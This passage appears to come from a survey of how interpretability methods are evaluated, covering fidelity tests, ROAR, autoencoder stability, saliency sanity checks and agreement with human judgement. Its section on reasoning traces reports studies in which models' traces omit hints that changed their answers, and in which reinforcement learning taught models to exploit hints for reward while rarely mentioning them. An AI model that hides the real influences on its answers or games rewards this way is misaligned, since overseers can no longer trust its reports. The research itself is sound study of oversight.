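A feature attribution produces no outputs of its own to compare with the model's, so researchers test it by altering the input. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests for image classifiers. In the deletion test, they remove pixels from an image in order of importance, as ranked by the heat map, and record the probability of the predicted class $c$ at each step. In the insertion test, they start from a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

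$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_{+t})\,dt.$$

Here $x_{-t}$ is the image without the top-ranked fraction $t$ of its pixels, and $x_{+t}$ is the blurred image with that fraction restored. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

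Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately left people out of these tests because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. Researchers who compared the heat map with a box that a person had drawn around the car would penalise the map for correctly highlighting the road.

The deletion test works well for the X-ray classifier when the image contains a marker. A map that ranks the marker first gets an almost perfect score, because the probability of pneumonia drops sharply once the marker is deleted. But when there is no marker, the classifier outputs "healthy" because the marker is missing. Deleting pixels can't add a marker, so every map gets the same score regardless of its accuracy.

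### Images unlike the training data

An image with thousands of pixels greyed out looks unlike anything in the training data. When the model's output changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is the loss of important information or just the strangeness of the image.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much replacing pixels can lower a network's accuracy by making images unfamiliar. The experiment replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

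They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they replace the top-ranked fraction $t$ of pixels with the average colour in every training and test image. They then train a new network $f_t$ from scratch and measure its accuracy on the altered test images:

$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \Pr\bigl[f_t(x_{-t}) = y\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. A lower value is better, because it suggests that the method found pixels the network couldn't do without. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting. Three common methods, including simple gradient maps, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only two methods, which combine many noisy versions of a map, clearly beat it.

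Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the heat map explains the original network and ROAR tests a new one. If researchers removed the marker from every X-ray and retrained, the new classifier might learn to use signs of disease in the lungs and become more accurate. ROAR would then give a bad score to a map that had correctly identified the marker. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR can miss important inputs when others carry the same information. They recommend testing several values of $t$, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant inputs are gone. This would show when the X-rays had lost all signs of disease, but not which signs the original classifier had used.

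ROAR scores can also improve when a heat map gets worse. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps before running the test. Blurring a map can't add any information about the model, as a standard result in information theory guarantees:

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

$A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. Blurring the map improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

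The likely reason is that a blurred map removes solid patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they removed half of each image as random single pixels, but only 28% of the time when they removed half as one random rectangle. ROAR would rank the rectangle far higher, even though neither choice used any information about the model.

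### What replaces the deleted pixels

Researchers who delete a pixel have to put something in its place, such as black, grey, noise or a blur. Petsiuk and colleagues started their insertion test from a blurred image because an oval patch on a plain background can look like a balloon to the classifier. They used a constant colour for their deletion test because a good classifier can often guess what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

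These choices can decide which method wins. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with a range of replacement values, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly from one value to another. They then proved that the same thing happens with a linear model,

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

In a linear model, setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking uses each weight times its input. Adding noise $\xi$ to the feature changes the output by $w_i\xi$, so the best ranking uses only the weights. Suppose a model has two features with weights of 3 and 1 and inputs of 0.1 and 1. Zeroing them changes the output by 0.3 and 1, so the second feature looks more important. Adding the same noise to each makes the first look three times as important as the second. The model's workings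 are fully visible, so the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

Rankings from the insertion test were much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the test mainly measured how quickly a map made the image look normal again. Picard and colleagues also found that, among the usual replacement values, those that removed more information made the images stranger. They propose building each network a replacement image that activates none of the features in its second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

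### When fidelity metrics disagree

The deletion and insertion tests can rank methods differently even when researchers run both carefully. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharply focused maps, while insertion favours maps that spread importance over a wider area. As a result, RISE did best on insertion, and the paper's own method did best on deletion.

Other metrics disagree too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Tomsett and others in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that interpret documents. Some metrics gave moderately similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65, but two matched none of the others. One of the two was infidelity, which compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the actual change.

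It would be natural to conclude that most of these metrics are wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue instead that they often test different claims. They discuss two metrics by DeYoung and others for explanations that select a set of important features $R$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

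Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, $x^R$ contains only the selected features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains everything else. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features support the answer by themselves, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means $s$ falls sharply without them.

The two can conflict. For example, a hypothetical fraud detector flags a payment if the customer uses a new device at night or a foreign shop charges a large amount. One payment has all four features, and $s$ is 1 if the model flags it and 0 otherwise.

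| Selected features | With only these | Without these | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device, night | Flagged | Flagged | 0 (good) | 0 (bad) |
| New device, foreign shop | Not flagged | Not flagged | 1 (bad) | 1 (good) |

Both explanations state something true. A new device at night is enough to trigger the alarm, and removing the new device and the foreign shop is enough to stop it. Neither metric is wrong, but someone who asks only for "the most faithful explanation" hasn't specified which of these facts she wants.

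Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should settle such choices where it can. Their case study concerns US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and found that the purpose of the notices justified some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

Their argument is more convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness than for replacement values. An auditor can say whether she wants to know what would trigger an alarm or what would stop it, but she rarely has a reason to prefer grey pixels to noise. If a result depends on the choice of replacement value, she should treat it as unreliable.

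### Interventions inside the network

Researchers who study a network's internal mechanisms can alter the computation directly, so they have a better chance of showing how the model produces its outputs. Barez and colleagues propose judging such work on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? |
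| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed? |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people predict the model or repair it? |

For causal validity, Barez and colleagues give scores for necessity and sufficiency. Let $M$ be the model's average performance on some behaviour and $S$ a set of components, such as features or parts of a circuit. Then

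$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M}.$$

Researchers switch components off by replacing their activations with reference values, such as zeros or averages. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 20% with $S$ switched off, and 60% when only $S$ works normally. Necessity is then $1 - 20/80 = 0.75$, and sufficiency is $60/80 = 0.75$. Higher is better for both scores, unlike in DeYoung's version of sufficiency, where lower is better.

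For methods that reconstruct activations, such as sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues include loss recovery among the measures of completeness:

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

Loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts text. $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{reconstructed}}$ is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when researchers wipe out those activations. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 8.0, loss recovery is $(2.3-8.0)/(2.0-8.0) = 0.95$. The score is this high partly because the comparison is with a model that has lost a whole layer of activations. The score also averages over many texts, so an autoencoder, like the surrogate at the bank, could omit whatever produces a rare harmful behaviour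 and barely lower its score.

The earlier problems also return in new forms. Researchers have to choose reference activations, just as they have to choose replacement pixels. Networks often have redundant pathways, and Barez and colleagues note that this makes strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve. A network with two routes to the same answer can lose either one without changing its output, so a component the model uses may have a necessity score near zero.

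A component can also be necessary for a behaviour simply because it supports everything the model does, in which case removing it would ruin any behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore add a specificity score, which divides the component's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. They also recommend removing random sets of components of the same size for comparison. Despite these problems, passing such tests is better evidence about a mechanism than a surrogate's high agreement with the model, because the researchers have interfered with the mechanism and observed the result.

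### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Some standard scores for sparse autoencoders barely distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations they had built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four scored about 71% on variance explained, a common measure of how well an autoencoder reconstructs its input. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

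Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with versions trained while some parts stayed at, or close to, their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match with known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
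| Precise editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Label quality here means how well a language model can use a feature's label to tell which texts activate the feature. The random versions scored slightly better on editing, even though editing is a causal test, and almost as well on every other measure.

If an autoencoder can score nearly as well without learning most of its features, the scores can't be good evidence that it has found the model's own features. But these results don't rule out that trained autoencoders find something real. The baselines still learned some of their weights, and one version let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start.

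Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on trained language models and on models with random weights, at sizes of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, autoencoders for the two kinds of model had similar scores for label quality and reconstruction, although label quality separated them better when the models were small.

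A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a well-labelled feature in it must reflect something simple about the text, such as the presence of a particular word. Heap and colleagues found that features depended less on single words in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. This suggests that the later features in trained models were more abstract, a difference the usual scores don't capture. Loss recovery isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with either its original or its reconstructed activations.

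### Reasoning traces and hints

Reasoning traces are harder to test because they are long and could be wrong in many ways. The most common test plants a single cause of the model's answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced the answer and look for an acknowledgement in the trace:

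$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

The best-known results come from Yanda Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young recounts, they added six types of hint to exam-style questions from the MMLU and GPQA datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could teach models to exploit hints for reward while mentioning them less than 2% of the time.

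Young used the same six types of hint, but his result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice as high. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his standard for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The acknowledgement rate also varied by type of hint. Across his 12 models, it was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those citing a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before.

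The classification method can even change which model ranks first. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether a trace acknowledged the hint, but he also used a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of hints when Sonnet classified the traces, which placed it seventh of the 12 models, and 98.9% under the keyword-and-panel method, which placed it first. There is good evidence that traces often omit influences on the answer, but no single percentage describes how often, and rates for these models may not apply to newer ones.

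People who see only the final answer would learn even less. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a trace that omits the hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not be. If a hint leads the model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments then settle the answer, a trace that gives only the arguments is incomplete but still describes part of the reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating the acknowledgement rate as a measure of fidelity in general. It matters less when the goal is to find hidden influences, because the trace still gives no sign that the hint changed the answer.

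A trace that acknowledges the hint can also be unfaithful. Du and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint that suggested an answer. They again measured whether any step substantially changed the probability of the final answer. Such a step appeared in 58% of responses without the hint and 15% with it. With the hint, the model agreed with the suggested answer 95% of the time, so the outcome was usually close to certain before the reasoning began. A trace could mention the hint and then give several paragraphs of argument that didn't affect the answer.

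*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides other tests of a trace into three groups. Contextual tests edit the trace and check whether the answer changes. For example, Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened traces or inserted mistakes, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Parametric tests alter the model itself, for instance by making it unlearn a reasoning step. Mechanistic tests compare the trace with the model's internal activity. Training a model to do better on one kind of test may not help it on the others, so a developer who reports a more faithful model should say which test it passed.

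### What a faithful explanation licenses

The marker rule is a perfectly faithful explanation of the X-ray classifier. It matches the classifier's output for every patient at both hospitals and correctly describes how the classifier computes that output. Its fidelity is as high at hospital B, where the classifier is useless, as at hospital A. Fidelity is therefore a property of the explanation, and in this case the perfectly faithful explanation shows that the model is untrustworthy.

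A faithful explanation supports conclusions about the model within the limits of the tests it has passed. A radiologist who knows the marker rule can predict that covering the marker will change the diagnosis, and that the classifier will fail wherever markers and disease don't occur together. If the explanation had matched the classifier's outputs only on patients from hospital A, she couldn't safely apply it anywhere else. To decide whether to trust the classifier, she also needs to know whether the marker is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, which fidelity scores don't measure.

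A low fidelity score licenses much less. It gives her a reason to discard the explanation, but the model may still be excellent.

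## Robustness to perturbation

Researchers test robustness by making a change that should not matter, such as adding a little noise to an image, and checking what else changes. Fidelity tests instead compare an explanation with the model. The word "robustness" covers three properties with different implications for trust.

A model's output is robust if it stays the same when the input changes slightly. This is a property of the model, and researchers can measure it without generating any explanations. An explanation is robust if it stays the same under such changes. This depends on both the method and the model. A poor method can give erratic explanations even when the model is steady, and a faithful method will give them when the model is erratic. A finding is robust if it recurs when researchers repeat the work with a new random seed, other data or reworded prompts. If they change only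 the interpretability method's seed, the model is unchanged, so any disagreement comes from the method. If they change the prompts, the model itself may compute its answer differently.

### Explanations of nearly identical inputs

A simple measure of an explanation's stability comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For an input $x$, they search nearby inputs $x'$ for the one whose explanation differs most, relative to its distance from $x$:

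$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}.$$

Here $e(x)$ is the explanation, written as a list of scores, and $\epsilon$ sets how far the search may go. The measure is a local version of a Lipschitz constant. A value of 5 means that, in the worst case, the explanation changes five times as much as the input. No particular value is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods. They can't try every nearby input, so the search may miss the worst case and make an explanation look more stable than it is. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare each case only with similar cases in the test set.

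Most of the popular attribution methods tested were unstable. LIME and a related method, SHAP, gave similar explanations for neighbouring points when the model was a linear classifier, but often gave different ones when it was a small neural network. A barely visible change to one photograph of a dog moved the model's probability for "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

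Both maps correctly showed the model's gradient, and the model's sensitivity to individual pixels had changed, so the method is not obviously at fault. The experiment undermines the assumption that a map for one photograph also describes how the model treats similar photographs.

Researchers can make gradient maps more stable by smoothing them. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad, and of a variant of LIME, is at most

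$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma},$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the largest size of the model's gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A steeper model raises the limit, so instability comes partly from the model. Doubling the noise halves the limit. With enough noise, the map would be almost the same for every image, and the stability score would be nearly perfect.

The main weakness of the measure is that a faithful explanation can score much worse than an uninformative one. An explanation that never changes scores zero, the best possible value, but contains no information about any particular input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income for applicants under 30 and only repayment history for everyone else, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For an applicant with 0.7 on both, the model outputs 0.7 the day before her thirtieth birthday and the day after. A correct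 attribution to income and history switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of about 1.41. If the two inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input is 141, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. An explanation that always gave income and history equal weight would be wrong for every applicant but score zero.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognise the problem and think the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to debug a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including unstable influences. Someone who wants to learn about the world through the model may want an explanation even more stable than the model, so that it shows only what the model uses consistently. The first purpose matters more when deciding whether to trust the model, because an explanation steadier than the model could hide the erratic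 behaviour a user most needs to know about.

### Features that recur across random seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If two autoencoders with different seeds find different features in the same model, at most one set can be the model's own unique set of features. To measure this, researchers train $K$ autoencoders and average their agreement over all pairs. Barez and colleagues write the score as

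$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\text{Align}(F_i, F_j),$$

where $F_i$ is the set of features from seed $i$. $\text{Align}$ can be any measure of how similar two sets are, and much depends on this choice.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. A cosine that high is unlikely to arise by chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly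 always close to perpendicular. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one set of features at random, no feature had a match above 0.7.

Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders for each setting and required a feature to have a match in both of the others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. All the results below are for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ most active features for each piece of text.

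| Source | Language model | Criterion | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Shared by two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Shared by two runs | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, $k=64$ | In at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k=64$ | In all three runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k=128$ | In all three runs | 56% |
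| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k=256$ | In all three runs | 3% |

The 3% is partly due to features that were rarely active. Among the features that were active more often, about 16% recurred, still far below the other settings. All three teams also trained every autoencoder on the same data in the same order. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, this probably makes features easier to match, so completely independent runs might agree less.

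Average similarity can make features look more consistent than the share of close matches does. Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features and argue that high consistency is attainable. This average does not measure the share of features that recur. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders of two sizes and found that average similarity fell from 0.94 in the first layer to about 0.90 in deeper ones, while the share of features with a match above 0.9 fell from over 80% to between 55% and 65%.

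Better methods may raise these figures. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) optimised the active features separately for each input instead of computing them in a single step, which improved consistency across seeds by 17.6% over the average of six autoencoder designs. Longer training helps less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens of training text.

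A feature's label can predict its activity well even if the feature doesn't recur in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. In one of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting its activity. The matching feature in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the first autoencoder would have no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed.

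Gerasimov and colleagues argue that such features are not simply noise. Taken together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. The autoencoders seem to have represented that region along different axes, so a claim about the whole region may hold under a new seed even when a claim about one labelled feature does not. Removing unstable features did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the unstable features being rarely active.

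Unlike the autoencoder scores that barely distinguished trained models from random ones, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and trained new autoencoders on it. Automatically written labels could still score well. But agreement across seeds can also be high for trivial reasons. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, had used the same seed for all of them, which may explain why other researchers had found the autoencoders' features so easy to match across layers.

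A more stable autoencoder can be less faithful. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older design that penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features had 81% stable features, compared with 52% for TopK. But at a similar number of active features, the older design explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Randomising the model

An explanation should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and comparing the heat maps at each stage with the originals. In a second test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images.

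Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, barely changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a model. A developer who relied on these maps to debug a classifier could have been looking at outlines of the objects.

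Some other methods fell in between. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the positive and negative scores were so scrambled that their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero. People judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

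In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute what the tests show. They point out that many test images contain a single object in the middle. A random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to that object, so their maps could be similar and both be correct. They therefore built a task in which each image combined two photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task because it highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

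Yona and Greenfeld's experiment shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model. On ordinary photographs, however, a user of the method still might not be able to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from mediocre ones, since both methods they tried passed on their tasks.

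Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a model's layers are randomised. They prove that noise scores close to the best possible result when the change is calculated with a common measure of image similarity, because two random maps have nothing in common. They also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers receive no information about it, so the lake should stay dark on the map whatever the upper layers' weights are. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly better than several gradient methods on a fidelity test that involved covering parts of the image.

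For these reasons, a larger change in the map doesn't prove that a method is better. But a map that stays the same when every layer is random still fails, because the network has no learned computation left for the map to describe. The test is most useful for rejecting methods that fail completely.

### Stability and sensitivity together

A good explanation must therefore change when something that should matter changes, and stay the same otherwise. A useless explanation can easily meet one of these conditions, as the X-ray classifier example shows for an image that contains a scanner marker.

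| Heat map | Under slight pixel noise | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same map for every image | Stays the same (good) | Stays the same (bad) |
| Outlines from an edge detector | Barely changes (good) | Stays the same (bad) |
| Random noise | Changes (bad) | Changes (good) |
| Accurate map of the marker | Barely changes (good) | Changes (good) |

The changes a method should respond to depend on its purpose. Adebayo and colleagues suggest listing the changes a method does not respond to, and rejecting the method if the task requires it to respond to any of them. An edge detector may be enough for someone who only wants to find the objects in a photograph.

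An explanation can stay the same under pixel noise and change when the network's weights change, yet have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, a program could use the weights to pick an arbitrary patch of the image and highlight it every time. The highlighted patch would meet both conditions, and only a fidelity test could expose the problem.

The X-ray classifier passes every test in the table, and its output is also robust to slight noise. The noise doesn't hide the marker, so the diagnosis and the accurate heat map stay the same for every patient with a marker at either hospital. The classifier is still wrong about half the patients at hospital B. Adding pixel noise doesn't reproduce the change in which patients have a marker at hospital B, so a developer could test millions of noisy images from hospital A without learning how the classifier would perform at B.

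### Findings in a new setting

Moving a classifier to another hospital can also invalidate an explanation of it. Suppose researchers at hospital A find a feature in the classifier that is active whenever the marker is present. Of the 500 images that activate it, 450 come from sick patients, so they might label it "pneumonia" and find that the label works well. At hospital B, only 250 of the 500 images that activate it come from sick patients, and the label is useless. Repeating the work with new seeds at hospital A wouldn't help, because the same feature could appear each time and researchers could give it the same wrong label.

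Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) provides the broadest recent evidence about changes of setting. They studied circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using simple tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. For each task, they drew 100 new samples from the original examples and repeated the whole circuit search on each sample. They also tried new datasets, reworded prompts and different settings of the search method. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, would have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

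Méloux and colleagues found highly unstable circuits under nearly all of these changes. Part of the reason is that researchers include only connections that score above a chosen cut-off, and a new sample of prompts could easily move connections near the cut-off in or out of the circuit. Fast approximations of the scores also add noise. But when the researchers calculated the scores exactly, for GPT-2 small on one task, the scores still varied greatly from one input to the next. So some of the instability comes from the model, which seems to depend on different connections for different sentences of the same type.

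Low overlap weakens a claim to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour, although it doesn't prove that either circuit is wrong, since a network can have several routes to the same answer. A developer who monitored only the components in one circuit might miss the same behaviour when a user worded the request differently. These results come from small models and simple tasks, so the amount of instability in larger models could be quite different.

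To check a particular component, researchers can measure whether its effect survives rewording. Barez and colleagues propose the score

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}\right],$$

where $s$ is the effect of replacing the component's activations, and the variance and inner average run over paraphrases of the prompt $x$. If the effect is 0.4 for half the paraphrases and 0.2 for the rest, the score is 0.9. If it is 0.4 for half and zero for the rest, the score is 0.5. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a component with an effect of 0.001 every time gets a perfect 1. Researchers should report the average effect alongside it.

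Broad findings may hold up better than specific ones. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks that solve equations from physics. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found quite different features, with an average similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But by one measure, causal effects were about equally localised in networks trained from different seeds. This is encouraging, but the first result is for different autoencoder seeds and the second is for different network seeds, so they don't directly show that the broad finding survives a change of autoencoder.

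Even tools for detecting instability can fail in a new setting. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M to predict which features would recur, using six statistics from a single autoencoder. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It scored about 0.85 on a larger model from the same family but only 0.41 on GPT-2, because one statistic varied 142 times as widely there and dominated the others. After they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, the score rose to 0.77. They could detect the failure because they had also trained several autoencoders on GPT-2, which the classifier was meant to make unnecessary.

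## Agreement with human judgement

Many papers measure human agreement, also called plausibility, which is how closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give or accept. They do so because an explanation can match the model and stay stable under noise, yet look wrong to a reader. Researchers compare the explanation with annotations that people made beforehand, or ask people to rate it for clarity or helpfulness. For features inside a network, they check whether people or language models agree on a label.

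### Overlap with what people mark

For text, the usual reference is a *rationale*, a passage that a person has marked as the reason for the correct answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with rationales, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. If $E$ is the set of words an explanation highlights and $H$ is the set a person marked, two common scores are

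$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|E\cap H|}{|E|+|H|}, \qquad \text{IOU} = \frac{|E\cap H|}{|E\cup H|}.$$

IOU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose a person marks ten words of a review, and the explanation highlights eight words, six of which the person also marked. Token F1 is $12/18 = 0.67$. Twelve words appear in at least one of the sets, so IOU is $6/12 = 0.5$. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted passage as a match only if its IOU is above 0.5, so this passage doesn't match. If it had included one more of the marked words, its IOU would have been $7/12$, making it a full match.

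The reference marks depend on who makes them and what instructions they follow. When DeYoung and colleagues compared people's marks with each other or with the majority's, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, people read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If they answered "neither", they could mark words only in the second sentence. A model has to compare both sentences to answer properly, so an accurate explanation of a good model would lose points for marking words in the first.

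For images, a popular test is the pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). A heat map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object a person has outlined, and the final score is the share of maps that score a hit. Because only one point counts, a map can score a hit even if most of its brightness lies elsewhere. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a variant that avoids this by measuring how much of the map's total brightness falls inside the box a person drew around the object.

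Petsiuk and colleagues avoided comparisons with human judgement because they penalise a map for highlighting the road beneath a car, even when the model relies on the road. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) uses the pointing game anyway, but notes that misses of this kind may be the most informative results. The score can't distinguish them from misses by a map that is wrong about the model.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

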